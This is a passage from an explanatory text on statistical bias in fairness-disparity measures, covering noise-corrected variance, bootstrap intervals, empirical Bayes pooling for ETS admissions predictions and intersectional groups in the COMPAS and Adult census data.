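Ferrara and colleagues test one group at a time, but an auditor with rates for 40 or 100 groups often wants a single number for how much the rates differ. Developers use such numbers to choose between models, or to decide whether a model's performance varies more by age or by language. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the usual numbers are statistically biased, meaning they are too high on average, whether or not the model treats anyone unfairly.

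### One number for many groups

Suppose a model classifies 74, 78, 80, 82 and 86 per cent of the people in five groups correctly. An auditor could summarise the disparity in several ways:

| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Largest minus smallest | 86 − 74 | 12 points |
| Largest divided by smallest | 86 / 74 | 1.16 |
| Largest deviation from the average | 86 − 80 | 6 points |
| Mean absolute deviation | (6 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 6) / 5 | 3.2 points |
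| Variance | (0.06² + 0.02² + 0² + 0.02² + 0.06²) / 4 | 0.002 |

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is 4.5 points. Lum and colleagues found the first two summaries in Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft, and a measure of economic inequality in toolkits from IBM and LinkedIn. They found nobody using the variance, although it is the easiest to correct.

Papers still often report the gap between the best- and worst-scoring groups as a main result. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, use it to check whether a hate-speech detector's explanations match human ones equally well for eight groups. They note that small groups make the gap more uncertain. Small groups also make it larger on average.

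This happens because the summaries ignore the direction of a difference. Take a group whose true accuracy equals the average, and suppose that chance puts its observed accuracy 6 points too high half the time and 6 points too low the other half. The errors cancel out on average, but the absolute deviation is 6 points every time. Jensen's inequality states the general rule: for a convex function, one that curves upwards or has a V shape, the average of the function is at least the function of the average. The absolute value is convex, so

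E|Yₖ − Ȳ| ≥ |E(Yₖ − Ȳ)| = |μₖ − μ̄|.

Here Yₖ is the observed rate in group k, μₖ is its true rate, a bar marks the average over groups, and E is the average over all the samples the auditor might have drawn. Summing over the groups shows that noise inflates the mean absolute deviation. By the same argument, noise inflates the difference between the largest and smallest rates, since the highest observed rate is usually above that group's true rate and the lowest is usually below its own.

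A signed difference between two groups chosen in advance, such as women's rate minus men's, does not have this upward bias. *Beyond "Biased or Not"* (Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi, 2026) describes a simulation in which a model makes errors equally often in two groups of students, and small samples can push the measured bias up or down. The upward bias appears when the auditor drops the sign or picks the groups after seeing the rates.

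Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, considered a content-moderation system with a true error rate of 10 per cent in every language. The table gives the average gap they calculated between the measured error rates of the best and worst languages, in percentage points.

| Languages compared | 50 cases in each | 100 cases in each | 400 cases in each |
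|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 5.6 |

If a system serves ten languages equally well and is tested on 100 cases in each, its highest and lowest scores will differ by 9 points on average, purely by chance.

### How much of the variance is noise

For the variance, the size of the bias has a simple formula. Write each observed rate as the true rate plus an error, Yₖ = μₖ + eₖ. The errors are independent, average zero, and have variance σₖ², which is the square of the group's standard error. Then

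Yₖ − Ȳ = (μₖ − μ̄) + (eₖ − ē).

To get the variance, square this, add up the K groups and divide by K − 1. The true rates contribute the true variance. The cross terms average zero because the errors do. The squared errors would add up to Σσₖ², but measuring them from their own average, ē, removes one Kth of that and leaves Σσₖ² × (K − 1)/K. Dividing by K − 1 gives

expected observed variance = true variance + (1/K) Σσₖ².

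The observed variance is therefore too high by the average sampling variance of the groups. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80 per cent in each of 100 groups of 50 people. The true variance between groups is zero, but each group's sampling variance is 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032. This gives a standard deviation of 0.057, so measured accuracy will vary by about 6 points from group to group even though the model has no disparity. The best and worst groups will on average be about 28 points apart.

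The bias also distorts comparisons between attributes. Suppose a model is 90 per cent accurate for everyone, and an auditor divides 5,000 people evenly into 15 age groups or 40 language groups. Noise alone produces a standard deviation in measured accuracy of about 1.6 points across age groups and 2.7 across language groups, so the model looks less fair by language. When the groups are uneven, one tiny group can matter more than the number of groups. If one of five groups has only five members, its noise alone produces an apparent standard deviation of 6 points.

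### Subtracting the noise

Since the bias equals the average sampling variance, Lum and colleagues estimate that average and subtract it:

corrected variance = observed variance − (1/K) Σ Yₖ(1 − Yₖ)/nₖ,

where nₖ is the number of people in group k. The statistician William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954, and researchers who combine the results of many studies have used it since the 1980s. It can come out negative when the true variance is near zero, in which case they report zero. In their simulations the corrected estimates centred on the truth. (Partial pooling makes the opposite error, since pooled estimates vary too little, as the next section explains.)

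The correction works less well for the smallest groups. On average, Yₖ(1 − Yₖ)/nₖ is only (nₖ − 1)/nₖ of what it should be. The shortfall is 2 per cent for a group of 50, 10 per cent for a group of ten, and 100 per cent for a group of one, because one person's rate is always 0 or 1 and the formula then gives zero. Many groups defined by race and ten-year age band in the Adult census data have only one member, so the correction subtracts nothing for the groups with the most noise. Dividing by nₖ − 1 instead of nₖ removes the shortfall for groups of two or more, but the noise in a group of one can't be estimated from its single result.

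### Why bootstrapping brings the bias back

An auditor also needs an interval around the corrected variance estimate, and the usual way to get one for a complicated statistic is the bootstrap. A computer draws nₖ people from each group's data with replacement, so some people appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the statistic. It repeats this hundreds of times, and the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval.

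The bootstrap treats the observed rates as if they were the true ones. If a group's true accuracy is 80 per cent but it scored 86 by luck, the resampled rates scatter around 86. They contain the original noise plus a second helping from the resampling. The original noise has variance μ(1 − μ)/n. The resampling adds Y(1 − Y)/n, which averages μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n². The total is

2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n²,

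or nearly twice the original. For the 100 groups of 50, this is about 0.0063. The corrected estimator subtracts only about half of it, so the interval centres on an apparent standard deviation of nearly 6 points, although the truth is zero.

Lum and colleagues therefore subtract the whole expression for each group, with the resampled rate in place of μ. They call the result the double-corrected variance. They tested it on 1,000 simulated datasets in each of four scenarios, all with 100 groups. The groups had either 50 members each or between 10 and 90 members, and the true rates were either all 80 per cent or spread evenly from 10 to 90 per cent. The table shows how often the 95 per cent intervals contained the true variance.

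| True rates | Group sizes | Uncorrected | Corrected | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal | Unequal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Different | Equal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Different | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the true rates are equal, the double-corrected interval contains the true variance more than 95 per cent of the time. The true variance is then zero, the lowest value the estimate can take, so the interval can miss it only by being too high. The uncorrected intervals do badly even when the true rates differ. In that case the true variance is 0.055 and the average sampling variance only about 0.004, but the bootstrap includes this sampling variance twice, which is enough to push most intervals above the true value.

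The bootstrap also fails for the gap between the best and worst groups. In simulations with ten languages, Sabadin and colleagues found that a 95 per cent bootstrap interval never included a true gap of zero, and included a true gap of 10 points only 64 to 76 per cent of the time. They recommend the double-corrected variance for measuring variation across all groups. For the gap, they recommend shuffling outcomes among the groups many times, keeping group sizes fixed, and reporting how far the real gap exceeds the average gap after shuffling.

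Shuffling is a good test of whether any disparity exists, but the excess can understate a large one. Suppose the error rates in two groups of 100 are really 10 and 40 per cent. Noise adds almost nothing to this gap on average, because it will hardly ever reverse the order of the groups. The shuffled gaps still average about 5 points, and subtracting them leaves an excess of about 25 points when the real gap is 30.

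### The disparity in the census data

Lum and colleagues then applied their method to the Adult data, which has records of 48,842 people from 1994. They trained a model on 70 per cent of the records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and it was right for 87.3 per cent of the rest. They compared its performance across five racial groups, eight age groups and the 40 combinations of the two. (A later section returns to such combinations in the same data.)

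The groups differ greatly in size. White people make up 86 per cent of the test data, while American Indians and Eskimos make up 0.9 per cent, or about 130 people. The oldest age group, over 85, makes up 0.1 per cent, or about 15 people. The true positive rate is the share of high earners whom the model correctly classifies, so it is calculated from even fewer people in each group.

For both race and age, the intervals for the variance in true positive rate excluded zero when the variance was uncorrected, but included zero after the double correction. The uncorrected result is not strong evidence of a disparity, because it would have been almost guaranteed for any model. An uncorrected variance is positive unless every group in a resample has exactly the same rate.

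The double-corrected result does not show that the true positive rates are equal. As in the hiring audits, an interval that includes zero can also include large disparities, and with groups this small it is likely to. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that an auditor needs about 200 cases per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that one group has an error rate of 20 per cent when every other group's is 10 per cent. If four of the 15 oldest people in the Adult test data are high earners, the estimated true positive rate for those 15 could have a standard error of 25 percentage points.

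A disparity that affects only one group can also be hard to detect from the variance. If 99 groups of 50 have a true accuracy of 80 per cent and one has 60 per cent, the true variance is 0.0004, which is about the same as the standard error of the estimate, so the interval will usually include zero. Looking at the groups separately helps but isn't decisive, because among 100 groups that all have a true accuracy of 80 per cent, at least one will score 60 per cent or lower about 9 per cent of the time.

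To show that a disparity is small, an auditor has to choose the largest acceptable disparity and show that the whole interval lies below it. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) builds its tests around such a tolerance. One procedure certifies that a disparity exceeds the tolerance while limiting false accusations, and another screens for possible violations while limiting missed ones.

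### What researchers and toolkits do now

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes another way to correct for noise, called the "significant excess". This is the distance from zero to the nearer end of a group's confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. For Black people in the Adult data, the interval in the previous section ran from −13.0 to −9.7 points, so the significant excess is 9.7 points, although the best estimate of the gap is over 11 points. For the two girls under 18, the significant excess is zero.

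This measure avoids false alarms by tending to underestimate disparities, and it treats every group too small to test as having none. A developer could therefore improve the score by collecting less data. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), which Lum co-wrote, instead proposes measures that encourage developers to collect more.

The significant excess makes more sense in training, because a model that must remove every gap in its training data will give up accuracy to fix gaps that do not exist in the population. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* calls this problem "fairness overfitting". Its proposed method penalises a gap more heavily when the evidence for it is stronger. If the penalty were the gap divided by its standard error, training could lower the penalty by increasing the standard error without reducing the gap, so the method holds the threshold for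 noise fixed within each training step. On data with many small groups, the method gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness than the methods it was compared with.

Lum and colleagues assume that each group's estimated rate is correct on average. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) argues that small samples can distort some classification metrics even for a single group, and proposes a test of whether a small group's score is meaningful.

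Toolkits report uncertainty more often than they did in 2022, when Lum and colleagues found that neither Fairlearn nor LinkedIn's toolkit did so for its disparity measures. Fairlearn added bootstrap intervals in *v0.10.0*, and Google's TensorFlow *Fairness Indicators* also offers them, but both make them optional. *fairmetrics*, by Gao, Smith and colleagues, provides intervals for attributes with only two groups, where the auditor can avoid the upward bias by keeping the sign of the difference.

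Fairlearn's user guide *Confidence Interval Estimation* rightly warns that overlapping intervals do not establish equality. But it gives a bootstrap interval for the difference between the highest and lowest groups without mentioning that this difference is biased upwards. A user with ten equally served groups would get an interval that excludes zero and could easily mistake it for proof of a disparity.

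A developer with a correct interval still has to decide what to do. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, use the size of a gap, its uncertainty, the number of people in the group and the losses from acting or waiting to choose one of four recommendations: fix the model, collect more data, keep monitoring, or do nothing for now. In their simulations, this reduced the average loss from decisions by 19 per cent compared with acting on the observed gap alone.

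## Business school admissions and the first hierarchical estimates by race

The corrected variance measures how much a set of groups differs, but it doesn't give an estimate for any one group. Around 1981 the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which develops American admissions tests, needed such estimates for Black students at individual business schools, many of which had only a few.

Business schools predicted applicants' first-year grade averages from their undergraduate grades and Graduate Management Admission Test (GMAT) scores. Braun and Jones (1981), in *The Graduate Management Admission Test Prediction Bias Study*, found that a single equation for Black and white students tended to predict higher grades for Black students than they earned. A separate equation for Black students at each school would fix this, but the schools had too few minority students to fit one by the usual method,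 as Rubin (1982) explains in *Some Application of Bayesian Statistics to Educational Data*.

### Cleary's rule

ETS treated overprediction as a possible bias because of a definition that one of its researchers had proposed in the 1960s. According to Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, a test is biased for members of a group if the predictions based on it are consistently too high or too low for them. If R is the predicted grade and Y the actual grade, an unbiased test satisfies

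average of Y among people with R = r and A = a equals r, for every group a and every r.

This rule is a version of sufficiency that compares average outcomes rather than whole distributions, so it has the same weakness as comparing average scores. Two groups with the same predicted grade can earn the same average grade even though far more members of one group fail. For a yes-or-no outcome, the rule amounts to calibration within each group.

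Cleary compared Black and white students at three integrated colleges and found no significant difference in two of them. At the time, people mainly worried that equations designed for white students would underpredict Black students' grades and so keep out applicants who would have done well. Temp (1971), also in a report called *Test Bias*, looked for this underprediction at 13 institutions. Mbekeani and Koretz (2024) report in *Differential Prediction for Disadvantaged Students and Schools* that studies of college admissions tests have on average found the opposite, with Black and Hispanic students earning lower first-year grades than their test scores predict. American credit scores likewise overpredict repayment by Black borrowers.

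Overprediction makes an applicant look stronger, so correcting it makes Black applicants look weaker at the admissions stage. With separate equations for Black and white applicants, a Black applicant gets a lower prediction than a white applicant with the same grades and test score, so the predictions satisfy Cleary's rule but violate conditional parity given grades and test scores. Cleary's rule also assumes that first-year grades are a fair measure of performance. If a school teaches its Black students badly or marks them harshly, an equation that accurately predicts their lower grades still satisfies the rule.

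### Too few students for a second equation

The usual way to fit a prediction equation is least squares, which chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors. A small group barely affects that sum. Suppose a school has 96 white and four Black students, and the Black students earn 0.2 grade points less than white students with the same record. If the two groups have similar records, the best single equation would look very accurate overall, but its predictions would be 0.008 points too low for white students and 0.192 points too high for Black students.

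An equation that predicts business school grades from undergraduate grades and one test score has three coefficients (a constant and a multiplier for each predictor), so least squares needs at least three Black students to determine a separate equation for them. With exactly three, the equation will normally fit their business school grades perfectly, even if those grades were partly luck. With one or two, infinitely many equations fit equally well. Braun and Jones (1982), in *Unbiased Predictions in Sparse Data Problems GMAT*, describe the central problem as making stable, unbiased predictions for groups whose members are thinly spread across many institutions.

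Fitting one equation to Black students from all the schools would provide enough data, but some schools mark more strictly than others. If a strict school enrols a large share of the country's Black business students, the effect of its marking will look like a characteristic of Black students in the combined equation. Berkeley's overall admission rates were misleading for a similar reason.

### Borrowing from other colleges

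The solution came from an old formula for test scores. In 1927 the psychologist Truman Kelley proposed estimating a person's true score by

r × own score + (1 − r) × average score,

where r is the reliability of the test, the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between people. Novick, Jackson and colleagues (1971), in *Applications of Bayesian Methods to the Prediction of Educational Performance*, illustrate it with a student who gets two mathematics questions wrong, which projects to a score of 10 on the full test. The average at the student's high school is 25. Two questions have a reliability of perhaps 0.3, so the estimate is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 25 = 20.5. With the whole test, the reliability might be 0.9 and the estimate would be 11.5.

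Chance errors in the test may be one reason a single equation overpredicts. Suppose two groups average 450 and 550 on a test with a reliability of 0.9, and a member of each scores 500. By Kelley's formula, their estimated true scores are 495 and 505. If grades depend on true ability in the same way in both groups, a single equation based on test scores will overpredict for the group with the lower average. Many people would object to using the formula on applicants, because those in a group with a low average would be marked down for belonging to it.

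The statistician Dennis Lindley applied the same logic to prediction equations in 1970. His method estimates each college's coefficients as a weighted average of its own least squares coefficients and the average coefficients of similar colleges. Novick and colleagues tested the method for the American College Testing Program (ACT), which supplied colleges with equations for predicting first-semester grades. ACT required at least 100 students from a college in a single year, because smaller samples gave erratic results. This minimum excluded many small colleges and made it hard to fit separate equations for different kinds of students.

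They used data from 22 junior colleges and predicted grades from ACT's tests in English, mathematics, social studies and natural sciences. Even with 100 or more students per college, least squares produced some odd equations. In nine colleges, a higher science score lowered the predicted grade. At one college with 118 students, an extra point in English added only 0.005 to the predicted grade, while an extra point in social studies added 0.042. Pooling changed these figures to 0.042 and 0.017, much closer to those at other colleges. It also gave every college the same science coefficient, just above zero.

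Least squares minimizes the squared error for the students used to fit an equation, so pooled equations always fit those students a little worse. Novick and colleagues therefore fitted the equations to students from 1968 and used them to predict the grades of students from 1969. When they kept only a quarter of the 1968 students, between 26 and 184 per college, pooling reduced the average squared error in all 22 colleges, by 9.7 per cent on average. With all the students, the improvement was only about 1 per cent. When they fitted separate equations for men and women, the improvement was more than 10 per cent.

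This is good evidence that pooling helps in small samples, although the colleges were a favourable case. Novick and colleagues had chosen them for their similar curricula and left out any that seemed different.

Rubin applied a related method to 82 law schools in work first published in 1980. Law schools fitted a new equation to recent students each year, and the weight on undergraduate grades could change sharply from year to year. Rubin's pooled equations were more stable and predicted later students' grades better.

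### A distribution of equations

Rubin then worked with Braun, Jones and Dorothy Thayer on the business schools. Braun, Jones and colleagues (1983), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Coefficients in the General Linear Model*, use a hierarchical model, in which every school has its own coefficients and these come from a shared distribution. In its general form, the model is

Yᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ·βⱼ + eᵢⱼ, with βⱼ ~ N(μ, Σ).

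Yᵢⱼ is the first-year average of student i at school j, xᵢⱼ lists the student's predictors, such as undergraduate grades and test scores, and eᵢⱼ is an error with variance σ². The list βⱼ holds the school's coefficients, which can include one set for white students and another for Black students. In the second part of the formula, these lists follow a normal distribution across schools. Its mean μ gives the average equation, and Σ describes how much each coefficient varies between schools and which coefficients tend to vary together.

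A Bayesian analyst would use the shared distribution as a prior for each school, but μ and Σ are unknown. Empirical Bayes estimates them from all the schools' data and then treats the estimates as exact. This ignores some uncertainty, which matters most when there are few schools. A fully Bayesian analysis avoids the problem by giving μ and Σ priors, but it takes much more computing.

The estimate for school j is

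(Σ⁻¹ + Xⱼ′Xⱼ/σ²)⁻¹ (Σ⁻¹μ + Xⱼ′yⱼ/σ²),

where Xⱼ is a table with one row for each student at the school and yⱼ lists their grades. This is a weighted average in matrix form. Σ⁻¹ measures how precisely the other schools indicate what the coefficients should be, and Xⱼ′Xⱼ/σ² measures how precisely the school's own data do.

Least squares has to invert Xⱼ′Xⱼ, which is impossible if the school has fewer students than coefficients (the data then have deficient rank). Adding Σ⁻¹ makes the inversion possible, so the formula gives an estimate for every school. If a school has one Black student, many equations would match that student's grade exactly. The model moves the average equation part of the way towards that grade, making the largest changes to the coefficients that vary most between schools.

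A school with no Black students also gets an equation for them. If schools that give white students high grades tend to do the same for Black students, Σ reflects this, and the school's white students help to predict how a Black student would do there. All the data on Black students behind this prediction come from other schools, and nobody can check the prediction until the school admits Black students.

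Braun and Jones report that the new predictions were substantially better than those from a single equation for both races. Some of the improvement could come just from including race, since subtracting the same amount from every Black student's prediction would remove the average error. The ACT experiment is better evidence for pooling itself because it compared pooled equations with separate ones.

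A later ETS study shows how much data the method needs to answer questions about race. In *Use of Empirical Bayes Methods in the Study of the Validity*, Braun and Jones (1984) had records for 6,946 graduate students in 190 departments, or about 37 per department. ETS had previously reported how well each predictor worked on its own, because equations with several predictors were too unreliable. Empirical Bayes made it possible to use several predictors together, but Braun and Jones left for future work whether the predictors worked equally well for different groups within a department.

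### The pooling weight

A simplified version of the calculation uses one number per school, the school's true overprediction θ. This is the average amount by which a single equation would overpredict Black students' grades there in the long run. Suppose θ has mean μ and standard deviation τ across schools. A school with n Black students has an observed overprediction y = θ + e, where the chance error e has variance σ²/n.

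Consider estimates of the form μ + w(y − μ), which move from the overall average towards the school's own figure by a fraction w. The error of such an estimate is

μ + w(y − μ) − θ = we − (1 − w)(θ − μ).

Since e and θ are independent, the average squared error is

w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²τ².

The first term is the cost of trusting a noisy figure, and the second is the cost of ignoring real differences between schools. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives wσ²/n = (1 − w)τ², so the best weight is

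w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n).

This derivation does not require normal distributions, but if the distributions are normal, the result is also the posterior mean. The result has the same form as Kelley's formula, because w is the share of the variance in the observed figures that reflects real differences. Lindley and Smith (1972), in *Bayes Estimates for the Linear Model*, note that the most extreme values move the furthest.

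For an invented example, let the average overprediction be 0.2 grade points, with τ = 0.1 and σ = 0.4. One school shows an overprediction of 0.7. The estimate for that school depends on how many Black students it has:

| Black students | Weight on the school's own figure | Pooled estimate | Standard deviation of what remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
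| 16 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| 64 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| 256 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

With four students, σ²/n is 0.16/4 = 0.04, so w is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 and the estimate is 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. With 64 students, σ²/n is 0.0025, so w is 0.8 and the estimate is 0.6.

The weight can also be written as n/(n + σ²/τ²), which here is n/(n + 16), so the other schools count as much as 16 imaginary students with an average overprediction of 0.2. *MESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) applies the same weight, written as n/(n + λ), to scores for small intersectional groups, but treats λ as a setting to choose instead of estimating it from the variation between groups. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) uses a related compromise to decide how much each group should count in training.

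To estimate the shared distribution, Braun and colleagues used expectation-maximisation (EM), the algorithm that Binkyte and colleagues later used to recover true ability from test results. The unknown quantities here are the schools' true values. The algorithm starts with a guess at μ and τ², calculates the pooled estimates, and uses them to improve the guess. The new μ is the average of the pooled estimates. The new τ² is the average over schools of

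(pooled estimate − μ)² + wσ²/n,

where the second term is the variance of what remains uncertain about the school's true value. The algorithm repeats these steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose every school has four Black students, σ is known to be 0.4, and the observed overpredictions have a variance of 0.05 across schools. A first guess of τ² = 0.04 gives a weight of 0.5. The pooled estimates then have a variance of 0.5² × 0.05 = 0.0125, and the remaining uncertainty adds 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, so the next guess is 0.0325. The guess after that is 0.028, and the guesses eventually settle at 0.01, which is the observed variance minus the sampling variance of 0.04. Lum and colleagues use the same correction for disparities. Without the term for remaining uncertainty, the guesses would shrink to zero and every school would get the same estimate.

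Houston and Woodruff (1997), in *Empirical Bayes Estimates of Parameters from the Logistic Regression Model*, write out the steps for whole equations and extend them to yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a student succeeds in a course. On college placement data, their pooled estimates were more stable than estimates from each group alone. ACT required at least 45 students per course for the latter.

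### Does pooling hide a school that really differs?

Pooling makes unusual schools look more ordinary. This is a serious drawback in an audit, because auditors most want to find the unusual schools.

In the example with four Black students per school, the raw figures have an average squared error of 0.04, and pooling reduces this to 0.008, a fifth as much. But at a school where the true overprediction is 0.7, the pooled estimate will average 0.3, which is too low by 0.4. The expected squared error at this school is 0.16 from that bias plus 0.0016 from chance, about four times that of the raw figure.

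More generally, pooling increases the expected squared error for any school whose true value is further from the average than

τ√((1 + w)/w).

With four students this distance is 0.245, so pooling makes the estimate less accurate where the true overprediction is above 0.445 or below −0.045. If the true values are normally distributed, about 1.4 per cent of schools are beyond those limits. With 64 students the distance falls to 0.15, and pooling makes the estimate less accurate at about 13 per cent of schools, though by much less at each.

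The James-Stein estimator has the same limitation. In 1961 the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein showed that, for three or more averages, it has a lower expected total squared error than the raw averages, whatever the true values are. Efron and Morris interpret it as a form of empirical Bayes in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, but the result does not require the true values to come from a shared distribution. The guarantee covers only the total error, so the estimates for some groups can still be less accurate than their raw averages.

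An auditor sees only a school's observed overprediction, whereas the objection assumes we know which school has a true overprediction of 0.7. In the example, about one school in 80 will show 0.7 or more from four students even if the model is right. Among schools that show 0.7, the true values average 0.3, so reporting the raw figure would exaggerate the problem at most of them. The pooled figures will be closer to the truth for most schools but far off for a few, and the auditor cannot identify those few from the four grades.

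This reply depends on the shared distribution having the right shape. Suppose instead that 95 per cent of schools come from the distribution in the example and 5 per cent come from a second one with the same spread, centred on 0.7. A school with four students and an observed overprediction of 0.7 then has a 39 per cent chance of coming from the second distribution, and its best estimate is 0.46 rather than 0.3. Small schools provide little evidence about which shape is right, but large ones provide more. An observed overprediction of 0.7 at a school with 64 Black students would be a four-in-a-million result under the original model, and the analyst should doubt the model before pulling the school's estimate towards the rest.

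### Pooling towards similar schools

The best remedy is often to pool each school towards schools like it. Pooling towards a common average makes sense if the schools are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results, the analyst has no reason to expect any particular school to be higher or lower than another. If the analyst knows that some schools give new students intensive tutoring and others do not, the schools are no longer exchangeable. The model can then replace μ with a prediction from the school's characteristics:

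μⱼ = γ₀ + γ₁zⱼ,

where zⱼ might be 1 for schools without tutoring and 0 for the others. Suppose that schools without tutoring have an average overprediction of 0.6. A school of this kind that shows 0.7 from four students would get an estimate of 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.62 if τ stayed at 0.1. In practice τ would probably fall, since tutoring would explain some of the variation between schools, and the estimate would move still closer to 0.6.

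Group-level predictors can also change how an overprediction is interpreted. Mbekeani and Koretz studied students who left New York City's public high schools in 2011 and enrolled in the City University of New York. After accounting for the characteristics of the high schools, they found no overprediction by race among students from the same high school. Overprediction was larger for students from high schools with a higher share of Black and Hispanic students. An analysis that ignored high schools would have attributed this pattern to the students' own race. The finding covers one city and one university system, so it can't show what caused the overprediction at business schools in 1981. However, the same confusion could have affected ETS's two equations.

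This remedy requires the analyst to know which characteristics matter, and the estimate for a school that is unusual for an unrecorded reason will still be pulled towards the wrong average. Race could also serve as a group-level predictor, but whether that is acceptable depends on what the estimates are for. Using race to estimate a disparity in an audit is quite different from a school using it to mark down an applicant.

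### Why pooled estimates vary too little

The pooled estimates as a set are too close together, even if each is the best available for its school. The raw figures have a variance of τ² + σ²/n, and pooling multiplies this by w², which gives wτ². Since w is below 1, this is always less than τ², the variance of the true values. With four students per school, the standard deviation is 0.22 for the raw figures, 0.10 for the true values and 0.045 for the pooled estimates.

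The difference matters to a regulator who wants to know how many of 1,000 such schools have a serious problem. About 23 would have a true overprediction above 0.4, but the regulator would count 186 using the raw figures and almost certainly none using the pooled estimates.

The regulator can avoid this by using the whole posterior for each school. A school with an observed overprediction of 0.7 from four students has a pooled estimate of 0.3, but there is about a 13 per cent chance that its true value is above 0.4. Adding up these chances over all the schools gives the correct expected count, about 23. The same approach works for the largest value in a set. Rubin used Bayesian methods on eight SAT coaching experiments to estimate how much the most successful programme helped. The largest of eight observed effects is usually too high, for the same reason that the observed gap between the best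 and worst groups is. The largest of the pooled effects tends to be too low. A computer can instead draw many sets of eight possible true effects from the posterior and record the largest in each.

Ranking schools requires similar care. Suppose one school shows an overprediction of 0.7 from four students and another shows 0.35 from 64. Their pooled estimates are 0.30 and 0.32, so pooling reverses the order. There is still a 42 per cent chance that the first school has the larger true overprediction, which a ranked list would not show. Laird and Louis describe empirical Bayes methods that estimate the ranks directly. The same ranking problem arises when governments compare schools by their pupils' results.

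If the regulator must publish a single number for each school, constrained estimates are a compromise. This method moves the pooled estimates away from their average until they vary as much as the true values should. When all the schools are the same size, this means replacing the weight w with its square root. The next table compares the options for schools with four Black students each.

| Estimate | Average squared error, all schools | Expected squared error where the truth is 0.7 | Standard deviation across schools | Figure for a school that shows 0.7 |
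|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.040 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| Pooled | 0.008 | 0.16 | 0.045 | 0.30 |
| Constrained | 0.011 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Overall average for every school | 0.010 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |

The constrained estimates halve the error at the unusual school and put about the right number of schools above 0.4, but they slightly increase the average error. They are no better at identifying which schools are above 0.4, because stretching the estimates doesn't change their order. With four students per school, even the pooled estimates are only slightly more accurate on average than assigning every school 0.2. Here, pooling mainly keeps the auditor from mistaking chance differences for real ones, and finding the schools that really differ would take more students.

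## Recidivism scores and groups defined by several attributes

Unlike the business schools, groups defined by several attributes overlap. Black women share a race with Black men and a sex with white women, so data on both can help an auditor estimate how a predictor treats Black women. In *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) built a hierarchical model around this idea and tested it on the Adult census data and on COMPAS, the court score that ProPublica reported on in 2016.

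Northpointe's COMPAS score rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* covers 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and counts a score of 5 or more as higher risk. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, 45 per cent of Black and 23 per cent of white defendants had a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, 28 per cent of Black and 48 per cent of white defendants had a low-risk score. Northpointe replied that COMPAS was about equally accurate for both groups. ProPublica answered that things looked very different to defendants wrongly classified as future criminals. Both sides had a point, because 51 per cent of Black and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, and with unequal base rates an imperfect score cannot in general satisfy both separation and sufficiency. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's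 COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found a data-processing error that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent but hardly affected the disputed error rates.

The dispute was about two large groups, and the same data provide much less information about small ones. ProPublica also estimated how race affects the odds of a higher-risk score among otherwise similar defendants. Its best estimate for Native Americans is four times the odds for white defendants, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.9 to 18 times.

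### How the cells empty

Checking race and sex separately can miss severe discrimination. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes an imaginary classifier that approves only Black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, it approves half of each race and half of each sex, but no Black women and no white men. The paper calls this fairness gerrymandering and reports similar violations in models trained on real data. Any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it got wrong, so an auditor can't demand parity for every conceivable group and has to define the groups using attributes chosen beforehand.

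Each attribute added to the list divides the data further. Foulds and colleagues counted the people in each group of the Adult data, with nationality recorded only as American or other:

| Attributes | Median group | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 14,719 | 9,216 |
| Gender and nationality | 5,195 | 963 |
| Gender, nationality and race | 172 | 5 |

With all 40 nationalities there are 400 possible combinations, and only 157 of them have more than one member.

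Minorities are more likely to be in small cells. In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) divided the Adult data into cells by ten characteristics, including education and occupation. Cells of 25 people or fewer contained 37 per cent of non-white people but 9 per cent of white people.

### Differential fairness and subgroup fairness

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, summarise the disparities between many groups by limiting the ratio between any two groups' rates. A decision is ε-differentially fair if, for every pair of groups a and b and every possible decision d,

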